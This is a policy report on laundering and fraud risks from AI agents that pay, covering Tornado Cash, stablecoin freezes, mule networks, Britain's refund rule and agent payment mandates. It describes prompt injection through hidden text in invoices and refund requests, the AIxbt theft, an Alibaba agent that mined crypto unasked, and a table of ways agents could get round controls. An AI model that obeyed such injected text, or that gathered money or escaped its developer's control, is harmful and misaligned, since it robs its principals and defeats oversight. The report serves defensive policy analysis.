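In August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, but that was roughly all the money that had ever passed through it, including honest users' money. The firmer figure was the $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen and laundered there.

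The website went offline and many people stopped using the pools, but the contracts kept accepting deposits, including from North Korea. Sanctions work by making banks and companies refuse to deal with somebody, but a smart contract rejects transactions only if its code is written to do so.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, funded by the crypto exchange Coinbase. US sanctions law lets the Treasury block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude anyone from using them. The Treasury lifted all its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

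The ruling binds courts in only three states and concerns one sanctions law. It protects code that no one can change, so a mixer whose maker kept a key to change it might get no protection. The delisting meant the Treasury did not have to argue that point. Neither the ruling nor the delisting settled whether the people who made the software had committed a crime.

### The case against Roman Storm

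A New York jury considered that question in the summer of 2025, at the trial of Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's three founders. Prosecutors concentrated on what the founders still controlled after 2020. The founders ran the website through which most people reached the pools, stood to profit from its use, and carried on after learning that thieves were using it. In 2022 they added a filter against sanctioned addresses, but only to the website, so anyone could get around it by using the contracts directly. Storm's lawyers said that he had written privacy software and never held anyone's money.

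The jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Before the trial, prosecutors had dropped the argument that he should have registered with FinCEN. They relied instead on a part of the same law that forbids knowingly transmitting criminal money.

Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him despite the verdict. She heard arguments in April 2026 and had not decided by late August, when she set a retrial on the two unresolved charges for April 26, 2027. The Block puts the maximum sentence for those charges at 40 years. The existing conviction carries up to five years, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group that supports Storm.

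Storm's lawyers have cited a recent Supreme Court ruling that Cox, an internet provider, was not responsible for its customers' music piracy. The ruling only partly helps him, because Cox was a civil copyright case about a general-purpose service, while Storm's jury had to decide whether he had joined a criminal agreement.

The verdict settles little about software in general, because a jury's decision sets no precedent and this one may be overturned. It does show that someone who gives up control of the core code can still be convicted if they keep running a business around it. A Dutch court went further in May 2024, when it convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering itself and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. He appealed.

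US policy has been moving away from prosecuting developers. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new charges like the one Storm was convicted of against developers whose software is truly decentralised and never holds users' money. The House of Representatives had passed a crypto bill in July 2025, and a bipartisan group proposed another in February 2026 specifically to protect developers from prosecution.

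The founders of Samourai Wallet, another mixer, had a weaker defence because part of their service ran on a server they controlled. Police in Iceland obtained transaction data from it. The two men pleaded guilty and received sentences of five and four years in November 2025. The case involved more than $237 million in criminal transactions.

### Where somebody still has control

In decentralised finance (DeFi), smart contracts carry out trading, lending and similar services without a bank or broker. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) estimates that these contracts held about $86.6 billion in May 2026, up about 85% in three years.

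FATF's rules apply to anyone who has "control or sufficient influence" over a service, not to the software itself. The report sorts services into three groups on that basis. The first has controllers whom a regulator can name. The second clearly has controllers, but they hide behind anonymous addresses. The third is truly decentralised and falls outside the rules.

FATF suggests telling them apart by checking who can change or pause the code, who sets the fees, who receives them, and who holds the tokens that carry votes. Fewer than 1% of wallets may hold most of the votes in a service presented as a community. In the American case of Ooki DAO, the founders of a trading service advertised that they were handing it to its token holders to escape regulation, but they kept much of the influence. A court ruled in 2023 that the token holders' organisation was a legal "person" and ordered it to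 pay more than $643,000. The ruling is a weaker precedent because nobody appeared in court to defend the organisation.

Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's survey, 26 had assessed the risks of DeFi, and 132 had not identified any service on their territory that the rules cover. Two had licensed or registered one. In announcing the report, FATF (2026) described the 132 as not having implemented the rules. That is a different failing, because a country can have rules in place without having found a service to apply them to. According to 21 Analytics, a company that sells compliance software, only one jurisdiction reported any enforcement against a DeFi service.

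When no one controls the software, authorities can still act through the businesses around it. AI agents could get past each of these controls in a different way.

| Who has control | What they can do | How an AI agent could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Identify customers, report them and hold their crypto | Earn and spend tokens without exchanging them |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze tokens at any address | Switch to a token that nobody can freeze |
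| Website operator | Turn away addresses linked to crime | Send instructions straight to the smart contract |
| Holder of a key to the code | Pause or change the service | Use a service that nobody can change |

AI agents weaken controls applied through websites more than any other kind. These controls work on people because most people can't write instructions for a smart contract and need buttons to click. Japan is considering requiring companies that provide such interfaces to check their customers. An AI agent doesn't need the interface, so such rules will miss many of the payments that agents make on their own.

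### Freezing tokens

The issuer of a stablecoin usually writes the smart contract that records who holds it. In many of these contracts, every transfer first checks a list of banned addresses. If the police tell Circle that a thief's USDC is at a certain address, Circle can add the address to the list without knowing who the thief is. The contract then rejects any attempt to move the tokens, even though the thief still has the private key.

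This gives the authorities more power over a self-held wallet than over a suitcase of cash. That power also covers a large share of crypto crime. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that stablecoins made up 84% of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025, or about $129 billion. People traded $156 billion of stablecoins in a single day that October, so crime is probably a small share of stablecoin trading, although Chainalysis can count only the addresses it has linked to crime.

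Freezing is slow compared with the crimes, because someone has to notice a theft, trace the money and persuade the issuer to act before the tokens move. In April 2026 hackers with apparent links to North Korea took $285 million from Drift, a trading service, in about 12 minutes. About a quarter of the $292 million stolen from another service, KelpDAO, that month ended up frozen. In an earlier theft of nearly $1.5 billion, North Korean hackers moved the proceeds through more than 125,000 wallets. AI agents would make moving money this way easier, though ordinary scripts can already do much of it.

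Criminals can also switch to tokens that are harder to freeze. When the issuer of USDT, the largest stablecoin, froze addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in mid-2025, FATF warned that this might push Iranian users towards DAI, a stablecoin with no freeze function. Some services also lock up a stablecoin on one blockchain and issue a substitute on another, and the original issuer may be unable to freeze the substitute.

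An issuer could instead admit only addresses whose owners someone has identified. This is one of several checks that can be coded into the payment itself. Most issuers prefer to ban known offenders, because requiring identification drives away customers who want privacy.

Freezing can hurt honest people too. If a criminal's AI agent pays the tile importer in stolen USDC, a freeze on the importer's wallet punishes someone who delivered the tiles. Freezing a shared pool would lock up the money of everyone in it.

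### Marino and Juels on AI agents with crypto

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that such agents could cause kinds of harm that AI agents with bank accounts could not. In their central example, someone tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme.

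The first kind of harm is called autonomy. No bank stands between an AI agent and its money, and nobody can delete a smart contract, so a scheme could go on attracting victims after the agent that created it has stopped running. The second is anonymity. A blockchain address carries no name, and investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI agent is behind it. The third, automaticity, comes from contracts that pay by themselves once someone meets a condition. Criminals often don't trust each other to pay, but a contract removes the need for trust. An AI agent could therefore offer a reward for a crime, and whoever claimed it wouldn't need to know who was paying.

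Each of these can result from error, misuse or misalignment (an AI pursuing something its developers and users did not want). Marino and Juels open with three incidents that happen to illustrate one cause each.

An AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 in crypto and sent tokens worth $450,000 by mistake. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the transfer had no purpose other than the tip. A bank might have queried or reversed the payment, but a blockchain processes transfers without checking what the sender intended. The remedy for this kind of error is a spending limit, and anti-money-laundering controls would not help.

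An attacker inserted commands that made the AI agent AIxbt send away ether worth $100,000. This misuse left the attacker with money to launder, so tracing and freezing it could still have helped after the payment.

Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found that an AI agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and begun mining crypto (using computers to earn new tokens) without being asked. This is the closest real example of an AI agent committing an offence unasked, although it happened on Alibaba's own machines and nobody lost savings. The company's firewall flagged the activity. A money laundering control would have had little to detect, because newly mined tokens have no history of criminal use.

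Misalignment deserves separate treatment because the usual motive for laundering, to enjoy stolen money without getting caught, is missing. An AI agent might gather money because it helps with almost any goal, including goals that were harmless when somebody set them. Marino and Juels want developers to test for this before release, even in AI agents without a wallet, since an agent may learn to open one by itself.

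Marino and Juels acknowledge the objections that exchanges can identify people, blockchains are public, some contracts have an emergency stop, and Ethereum's users once collectively reversed a theft. Critics may also say that these are familiar crypto crimes, committed by AI agents instead of people. Marino and Juels reply that AI agents can work at a far larger scale and are prone to errors and misalignment in ways that change the problem.

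The argument is more convincing about what could happen than about how AI agents pay today. Almost all the money on x402 moves in USDC, which Circle can freeze, so the claim that no one can stop AI agents' crypto payments mostly doesn't apply to their current payments. It would apply to payments in ether or DAI. Some developers are building AI agents that run on decentralised networks with no single operator. If one of those agents did harm and held only tokens that nobody can freeze, it would be close to the case Marino and Juels fear.

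### Whether enforcement lands on entry and exit points

An obvious prediction from this history is that authorities will police AI agents' crypto where it is exchanged for ordinary money. The Binance case fits this prediction, and so does FATF's advice to governments on truly decentralised services, which is largely to work through exchanges, stablecoin issuers and websites.

Prosecutors went after Storm and the Samourai founders even though they worked in the middle of the chain, where crypto moves from one address to another. Like Binance, they ran a service, prosecutors could find them, and there was evidence that they knew about the crime. Exchanges are the most common target because they have offices, customers and a lot of money, but a service with only a server in Iceland can also be a target.

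The better prediction is that enforcement will target people who control a service. At least four of the first five US enforcement actions over AI agents' crypto payments, excluding actions against the criminals themselves, will probably name somebody who ran an exchange, a stablecoin, a wallet service, a website or a server. This prediction will be wrong if two or more of the five are against people who had only published code. It could also fail if Congress protects developers so broadly that the protection covers people who run websites.

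### If the money never leaves

FinCEN's approach since 2013 has relied on criminals eventually wanting dollars. Suppose an AI agent sells translations for $5,000 a month in stablecoins and spends $4,800 of it on computing power and data. It never opens an account at an exchange, so nobody checks where its money comes from. Stolen stablecoins could enter the business as payment for translations that no one ordered.

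Some people have already begun to pay with crypto directly instead of converting it to ordinary money first. In its stablecoin report, FATF says that North Korean organisations have used USDT in deals for military equipment and copper. FATF also says that data on purchases made with stablecoins remains limited, so it is unclear how common this is.

The exit from crypto moves to the seller. The company that rents out the computing power has to pay for electricity and wages mostly in ordinary money, so it sends its stablecoins to an exchange. The exchange sees a respectable company with thousands of buyers and can't tell which of them were criminals. It is in much the same position as a New York bank that holds an account for a foreign bank.

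Governments could therefore put duties on sellers. Singapore's Ministry of Law, in *FATF Publications* (2026), reminds dealers in precious stones and metals that they must check the identity of any customer who pays more than S$20,000 in digital tokens. That check is sensible for diamonds, which a launderer can carry away and resell, but would be absurd for a 14-cent purchase of data. A threshold on single payments would also be as easy for an AI agent to avoid as the cash threshold is.

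A criminal principal would still have trouble living inside this economy. Someone who wants a house in Boston needs a seller who will take stablecoins, and a property sale leaves records. Policing the exit therefore remains largely effective against people who launder money to spend it on themselves. It is much less effective against sanctioned governments that want goods, and perhaps ineffective against a misaligned AI agent, which has no use for a house. Such an agent would still need computers to run on, so the company renting them out may be the last business able to ask who is paying.

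## Money mules and deceived payers, 2016 to 2026

Bank accounts, unlike blockchain addresses, need a named owner, so a fraudster who wants to receive bank transfers without giving a real name has to use someone else's account. That person is a money mule, someone whose account receives criminal money and passes it on, whether or not they know where it came from. AI agents could make networks of these accounts cheaper to run, and criminals could trick honest people's agents into paying into them.

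### How a mule network works

Recruiters usually offer money mules easy cash. Mules keep a small cut of what they transfer, according to OCCRP's *International Anti-Money Laundering Operation Results in 1803 Arrests* (2021). Many don't realise they are part of a crime, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Euro Police Arrest Over 100 Money Mules*.

Suppose a fraudster poses as a bank's security team and persuades a retired teacher to move £24,000 to a "safe" account, which belongs to a student. Within minutes the student, or a fraudster with the student's password, sends £3,000 to each of eight other mules, who withdraw it as cash or buy crypto. The student's bank might notice a large sum that leaves as soon as it arrives. The other accounts each show only £3,000 coming in and £3,000 going out, as if the holder had sold a used car and paid a deposit on a flat. If the nine accounts are at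 nine different banks, no bank sees the whole pattern.

Europol, the EU's police agency, has worked with banks and national police on regular operations against mules since 2016. A one-week operation in 2017 identified 766 mules and 59 recruiters (AEB, *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week*, 2017). An eleven-week operation in 2021 identified 18,351 mules (European Banking Federation, *EMMA 7 press release*, 2021). A similar operation in 2022 identified fewer than half as many but led to more arrests, 2,469 compared with 1,803 (European Banking Federation, *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering*, 2022). The 2023 count was 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, about 23 mules per recruiter.

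These swings probably reflect how hard the police looked more than how many mules there were. The sums per mule are more informative. AEB's *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023) estimates that the 2023 operation prevented €32 million in losses, or about €3,000 per mule. The same calculation gives about €3,700 for 2021 and €2,000 for 2022. These averages are crude, but sums of that size wouldn't look strange in most people's accounts.

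Banks find far more suspected mules than police operations do. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) counted 238,396 suspected mule accounts closed in 2025, according to AMLP Forum, 22 times the number of mules in Europol's 2023 operation. A bank can close an account on suspicion, so some of the account holders were probably innocent. New British rules require payment firms to give customers 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing an account, with some exceptions. The exceptions matter because some suspected launderers used the 30 days' notice Commonwealth Bank gave them to launder more money.

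The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) now treats online fraud as a main source of criminal money. FATF (2026) announced in February that 156 jurisdictions, 90% of those it had assessed, had identified fraud as a major laundering risk. Much large-scale fraud comes from scam compounds, where organised groups run online scams from a single site. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (2026) describes compounds that combine fraud with the trafficking and exploitation of thousands of people. The groups running them launder the proceeds through mule accounts, shell companies and crypto.

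AI agents could take over much of the typing that scam compounds now force people to do. Agents can't open bank accounts in their own names, so this would not reduce the compounds' need for mules.

### Stopping the payment or getting it back

In authorised push payment fraud, the criminal tricks an account holder into sending money. The account holder uses their own password and device, so checks designed to keep thieves out of the account don't help.

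A payee-name check compares the name the payer types with the name on the receiving account before the money leaves. Britain's largest banking groups began introducing one in 2020, and it covered about 90% of transfers on the main payment systems, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator. Scams that redirect a payment, such as fake invoices and impersonation, have fallen from more than half of authorised-payment losses in 2020 to under a quarter, according to Payment Expert (2026).

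That is consistent with the check working, because these scams often pair a trusted name with a stranger's account number. But the share could also have fallen because other scams grew, and banks were improving other controls at the same time. The check does little to protect a buyer who knowingly pays a stranger for a sofa that doesn't exist.

British banks can also delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer, according to the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). Banks told Frontier that their specialists often have to talk to victims to "break the spell", since a victim who trusts the fraudster may insist that the payment is genuine. Frontier did not measure the effect of delays separately. One firm that added delays, along with new detection models and warnings, said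 its losses were about half its own forecast.

Sharing data would let banks see all nine accounts in the teacher's case. Banks told Frontier that real-time sharing remains difficult. Sharing is of little use until most firms join, and a small firm may pay more to join than it expects to gain. Efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

Once the money has gone, the victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to return whatever is left. In the first year of Britain's new refund rule, banks recovered some money in 28% of cases, and 16% of the value of refundable claims. In the teacher's case, 16% would be £3,840. There are no earlier figures to show whether recovery has improved.

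### Britain's reimbursement rule

Many large British banks had refunded victims under a voluntary code. Members of the code returned 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, compared with 17% at other firms. The bank that held the mule account generally paid nothing.

Since October 2024, when a fraudster deceives an individual, a charity or a very small business into making a domestic bank transfer, the victim's bank must usually refund up to £85,000 within five business days. It can deduct up to £100. The receiving bank, which holds the mule account, pays half of the refund.

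A bank can refuse a refund if the customer ignored warnings or otherwise took too little care, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rule excludes international transfers, payments to crypto exchanges and disputes over shoddy goods. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters in June that no other country required such refunds.

The biggest change was requiring the receiving bank to pay a share of the victim's reimbursement. MoneyGram earned fees from its corrupt outlets, whereas a British bank can now expect to lose money when it holds a mule account.

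### Whether fraud fell

Frontier compared scams by the date they happened. The monthly value of scams over Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all.

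Frontier takes this as a sign that the rule caused much of the fall, because the firms with the most to pay improved the most. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve the next whatever the policy. The interviews are better evidence that the rule had an effect. One firm that hadn't joined the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

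The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), objected that authorised-payment fraud had risen by 19% in 2025. Both figures could be right, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it, so the 2025 total includes many scams from before the rule. The total also includes business and international payments, which the rule doesn't cover.

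This explanation is less convincing for 2026. Losses in the first half of the year rose by 22% to £316 million and the number of cases by 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice within weeks when nothing arrives. Frontier had already found the number of scam payments rising again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams. The rule probably reduced losses at first, but some of that gain may since have disappeared.

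Fraud might have grown faster without the rule. In Ireland, which has no such rule, authorised-payment scams rose from 35% of payment fraud by value in 2024 to more than 45%, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. But a single neighbouring country is a poor control group for judging the rule's effect.

Victims have got more of their money back, with refunds rising from 54% to 65% of all authorised-payment losses in Frontier's data. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts the refunded share at 88% for claims that qualified under the rule in its first 18 months.

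### Cost, carelessness and who pays

Frontier estimates that the rule costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention and administration, less than the £73 million fall in fraud. But losses to international scams, which banks don't have to refund, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and if scams that victims have yet to report fell in line with the rest, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, not counting the distress the rule spared people.

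At most firms, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6%.

Critics also worried that refunds would make customers careless. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of care and 0.5% as false. The first figure may understate carelessness, because banks told Frontier that they found the carelessness exception hard to use even when they thought it applied. More reassuringly, a January 2025 survey found that only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, so it can't have made the rest careless.

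Banks' main complaint is that they pay for fraud that starts elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases started on online platforms and 16% on telecoms networks. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* calls for tougher duties on social media companies and says reimbursement isn't stopping fraud. Banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but their complaint is reasonable, because platforms can act against the fake advertisements they carry and the refund rule gives them no incentive to do so.

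### An invoice with hidden instructions

A criminal may soon have less need to deceive the account holder. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, gives a hypothetical example. A very small business lets an AI agent pay everyday bills under £1,000. A fraudster sends a bill with hidden text saying that the supplier's bank details have changed, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent pays the new account. The owner never sees the bill, clicks a bad link or approves the payment.

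Fraudsters can also deceive an AI agent without planting instructions for it. RUSI describes how they set up copycat sites after the shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed. By June, ChatGPT was including some of these sites in its answers to shoppers. An AI agent with permission to buy shoes could have paid one of them.

Existing controls would work differently on the invoice than on a phone call to the retired teacher.

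| Control | When a criminal deceives a person | When a criminal deceives an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payee-name check | The payer may ignore a mismatch | Software can refuse every mismatch, but the planted text may supply a matching name |
| Delay and a call | The victim may defend the payment | The owner has no reason to defend it |
| Written warning | The payer may read it | The owner may never see it |
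| Recall | The victim may realise within hours | The owner may learn only when the supplier asks for payment |
| Shared data on mules | Works if banks take part | Works equally well |

The hidden text can easily defeat the name check by changing both the account number and the payee's name to the mule's, so that the details the agent submits match. The business can avoid this by having its software take the supplier's name and account from its own records, never from the invoice.

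Delaying a payment should work better when an AI agent has been deceived than when a person has, because nobody has fooled the agent's owner. A bank that asks the owner, "Did you mean to pay this new account?" will usually get an honest and useful answer. But the bank has to reach the owner rather than an AI agent that answers the owner's messages, and it needs a reason to suspect a £900 invoice before it will ask.

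### Whether software can be deceived

One of the owner's two possible routes to a refund in Britain is the rule that banks must promptly refund unauthorised payments. But a customer can consent to payments in advance, and the bank, RUSI notes, can point out that the owner knowingly let the agent settle invoices. The owner can answer that permission to pay a supplier doesn't include paying a thief. That answer is stronger if the permission covered only known suppliers at verified accounts, and weaker if the agent could choose whom to pay.

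The second route is the reimbursement rule, which covers payments made when a fraudster uses dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying the wrong recipient. "Consumer" includes very small businesses, so this business would qualify. But the rule may not apply, because the fraudster lied to software rather than to a person at the business.

Read literally, the rule favours the bank, because the owner never saw the invoice and so formed no belief about the new bank details. Her best reply is that she believed her agent was paying her supplier, and that the fraudster's lie made this belief false. Treating the agent as a tool, as American agency law does, gives both sides an argument. The bank can point out that a tool has no beliefs, so nobody can deceive it, while the owner can argue that a lie fed into her tool is a lie told to her.

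The rule's purpose favours the owner. The criminal, the mule account and the loss are the same as if she had typed in the details herself, so it would be odd for her to lose her protection because she delegated the payment. But courts don't always interpret a definition according to the rule's purpose, and the bank would be paying for a risk that nobody considered when the rule was written.

The law firm Pinsent Masons expects that Britain will need to extend the refund rule to manipulated AI agents. UK Finance, which represents banks, called liability for AI agents unclear in its *Response to call for views* (2025) but warned against premature guidance. In July 2026 the government asked whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for payments by AI agents. The FCA then said it would develop a framework covering agents' identity, authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's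 *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) plans to decide on changes to the refund rule by May 2027, but its list of topics doesn't include AI agents.

### Sharing the loss from a hijacked AI agent

The receiving bank's half of the refund would work equally well for payments by AI agents, because that bank let a mule use its account, and how well it checked the mule doesn't depend on whether the payer was a person or a program. Frontier's evidence that firms improved most where they faced new costs suggests that this half is worth keeping.

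The sending bank's half is harder to justify. The bank may have seen only a £900 payment with valid permission, whereas the company that supplied the AI agent could have built it to ignore instructions inside invoices. If banks pay for every successful attack, that company has less reason to spend on security. The carelessness objection is stronger here, because a company that sells payment software will certainly know about the refund rule. Splitting the sending half between the bank and the agent's supplier would give both a reason to prevent the next attack, although a small supplier might not have the money.

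The £100 deduction is also poorly suited to attacks on AI agents. Suppose one piece of planted text makes 10,000 people's agents each pay a thief £50. The thief gets £500,000, and no victim gets a refund from a bank that deducts the full £100. Frontier found that firms outside the old voluntary code applied the deduction in 93% of cases, and former members in 53%. Persuading 10,000 people to pay £50 each would take many callers, but the same hidden text can work on every agent that reads it. Waiving the deduction when many customers report the same payee would make more sense for these attacks.

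None of these protections would have helped in the $100,000 theft from the AI agent AIxbt. The receiving address had no registered name to check, no bank was involved that could delay the payment, and the British rule covers only domestic bank transfers. Banks can often reverse a mistaken transfer, but Marino and Juels explain that a crypto payment becomes permanent once enough of the network's computers have accepted it. The attacker also didn't need a mule to receive the money, which makes it harder to predict how much criminals will need mules.

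### Running mule accounts with AI

A criminal could use AI agents to do most of the work of running a mule network. The agents could message recruits, log in to the accounts, split incoming sums and send them on within seconds. FATF's Horizon Scan already includes such a scenario. Faster onward transfers would probably reduce the 16% that British banks now recover, because victims and banks would still need time to notice the fraud.

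Managing mule accounts is only a small part of the cost, however. Suppose a mule keeps £200 of a £2,000 transfer, and the person who manages the account costs the network another £20. An AI agent that manages the account for free cuts the total from £220 to £200. If banks then get better at spotting mules, so that each account can carry only £1,000 before it closes, and each mule still wants £200, moving £2,000 costs £400. On these made-up figures, better detection by banks affects the network's costs far more than free AI labour does.

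This supports the prediction that people who have passed a bank's identity checks will remain the scarce resource in bank laundering, and that criminals will pay for their help. Mules already let criminals use their accounts in exchange for a cut of the money. An AI agent could pay mules too. Marino and Juels suggest that an agent with crypto could hire human helpers. An agent that had escaped its developer's control would, like a fraudster, need a bank account in someone else's name.

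But criminals don't have to pay for every identity they use. They can invent customers, at least where identity checks are weak. They could also hijack honest people's AI agents and use them as mules. Suppose £2,000 arrives in the tile importer's account, followed by a message asking its AI agent to refund the supposedly mistaken payment to a different account. If the agent obeys, a business that has passed every identity check has laundered £2,000 without knowing it or being paid for it. The bank can block this trick by letting AI agents send refunds only to the account the money came from.

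The owner of a hijacked account will eventually read the bank statement and complain, whereas a paid mule has good reason to keep quiet. Paid mules will therefore probably supply most of the accounts in the first five prosecutions of networks that used AI agents to move money through banks. This prediction is wrong if most of the accounts in those cases belonged to invented customers or to honest ones whose AI agents had been hijacked.

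## Permissions, limits and screening before a payment settles, 2019 to 2026

Banks usually spot a money mule only after stolen money has reached the mule's account. A control that acts before the money moves can prevent the loss, but it has to work quickly and with little information. Banks have long used sanctions screening and customer authentication in this way, and payment companies are now adding signed mandates for AI agents.

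### Names that almost match

Small differences in spelling can defeat sanctions screening. In November 2019 Apple agreed to pay the US Treasury about $467,000 after dealing with a sanctioned Slovenian app developer. Apple's software had failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's records, with "SIS d.o.o.", the name on the sanctions list. Amazon settled a similar case in 2020 after its software missed an address in "Krimea".

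Most screening software therefore also looks for near matches, for instance by counting the letters that differ between two names. A rule that allows one different letter matches "Krimea" with "Crimea", but it also matches "Marta" with "Maria", so a looser rule stops more honest people. The American credit bureau TransUnion used to compare only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because TransUnion had reported that his name matched one on the list. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. In 2021 the Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them pursue the claim over the contents of their files, because they were the only ones whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses.

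Crypto addresses don't have this problem, since an address either matches or doesn't. But a sanctioned person can create a new one in seconds.

Screening errors are harder to fix when payments are fast. A bank can hold an ordinary international transfer while an analyst compares birth dates, but an instant payment in the EU must arrive within ten seconds. Since January 2025, EU banks have therefore checked their customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of checking both parties to each instant euro payment. This would suit AI agents well, because if the tile importer's agent makes 300 purchases a day from two sellers, its bank would otherwise repeat the same comparison 300 times. But the method works only if each side has a firm that knows its customer, and a self-held wallet may not have one.

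### Europe's second factor

EU rules on strong customer authentication took effect in September 2019, although regulators gave firms until the end of 2020 to apply them to online card payments. For most online payments, customers must identify themselves with two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). The bank must also tie the approval to the amount and the payee, so a thief who intercepts the code for a €40 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €4,000 to someone else.

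Card fraud fell as the rules took effect. The European Central Bank put it at 0.028% of the value of card payments in 2021, the lowest share since the bank began collecting the data. In 2024 the bank and the European Banking Authority reported that card payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it. Card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rules may not apply.

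That tenfold gap probably overstates the effect, because payments to distant countries were already riskier. The comparison within Europe may understate it, since banks can skip the second factor for payments they consider safe. The rules almost certainly reduced fraud with stolen card details, but they do much less when a fraudster persuades the account holder to approve the payment.

An AI agent has no fingerprint, so its principal must authenticate in advance or approve each purchase. Banks can skip authentication for payments under €30 until these reach five in a row or €100 in total, depending on which limit the bank uses. If the importer's agent made 300 payments a day of €0.14 each, the importer would have to authenticate 50 times a day under the five-payment limit, or about once every two and a half days under the €100 limit.

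### Signed permissions

Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, writes that today's payment systems offer limited support for delegating authority to software. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to fill this gap. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

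The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two linked mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. When the importer asks for freight data, its AI agent drafts both. The importer then reads and approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code instead of an AI model. At this stage the mandates are "open", meaning they contain the agent's public key and conditions such as a maximum price.

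Once the agent finds a dataset, the seller signs the order. The agent then signs "closed" mandates that fix the seller, the price and the order. The seller checks that the order meets the importer's conditions. The company that holds the importer's card details, called the credential provider, separately checks the payment mandate before it releases anything the agent can pay with. These checks must run in ordinary code, and the seller and the credential provider both return signed receipts that can serve as evidence in a dispute.

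Somebody has to vouch that the importer approved the mandate. Under AP2, the importer can sign with a digital credential from an issuer that the seller trusts, or the company that supplies the AI agent can sign on the importer's behalf. The second option is simpler, but it puts sellers in the position of Danske's correspondent banks, which relied on another firm's word about customers they couldn't see.

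Mastercard announced a closely related scheme in March 2026. It developed the scheme with Google and planned to build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by AI agents (Fourez, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, 2026). The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), has three layers of signatures. The credential provider signs a record, valid for about a year, that ties the user's card to a key on their device. The user signs their conditions with that key, and these last between 24 hours and 30 days. The AI agent signs the final purchase, and that signature expires after about five minutes. Software enforces limits on amounts and merchants, but details such as brand and colour are included only for information, so an agent asked for a red racket may still be able to buy a blue one.

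Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps a shop distinguish approved AI agents from other bots. The agent signs its web requests, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Cloudflare, an internet company and partner in the scheme, runs this check for shops. Cloudflare looks up the key in Visa's directory, then confirms that the signature is valid and current and that nobody has copied it from an earlier request. A tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Agent Pay uses the same method.

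The signature in x402 covers the least, just an instruction to transfer a specific amount of stablecoin to a specific address. It proves that whoever controls the wallet's key approved the payment, but not what the principal wanted. Developers can combine the signature with a mandate, and AP2's documentation links to a sample that does so.

| Scheme | Who signs | What the seller can check | What the payer's side can check | Anti-money-laundering check |
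|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Seller, user or agent's supplier, AI agent | Order meets the conditions | Payee, amount and budget | None |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Credential provider, user, AI agent | Order meets the conditions | Payment meets the conditions | None |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | AI agent | Agent is registered and wants to pay | Visa can link the purchase to a cardholder | None among Cloudflare's checks |
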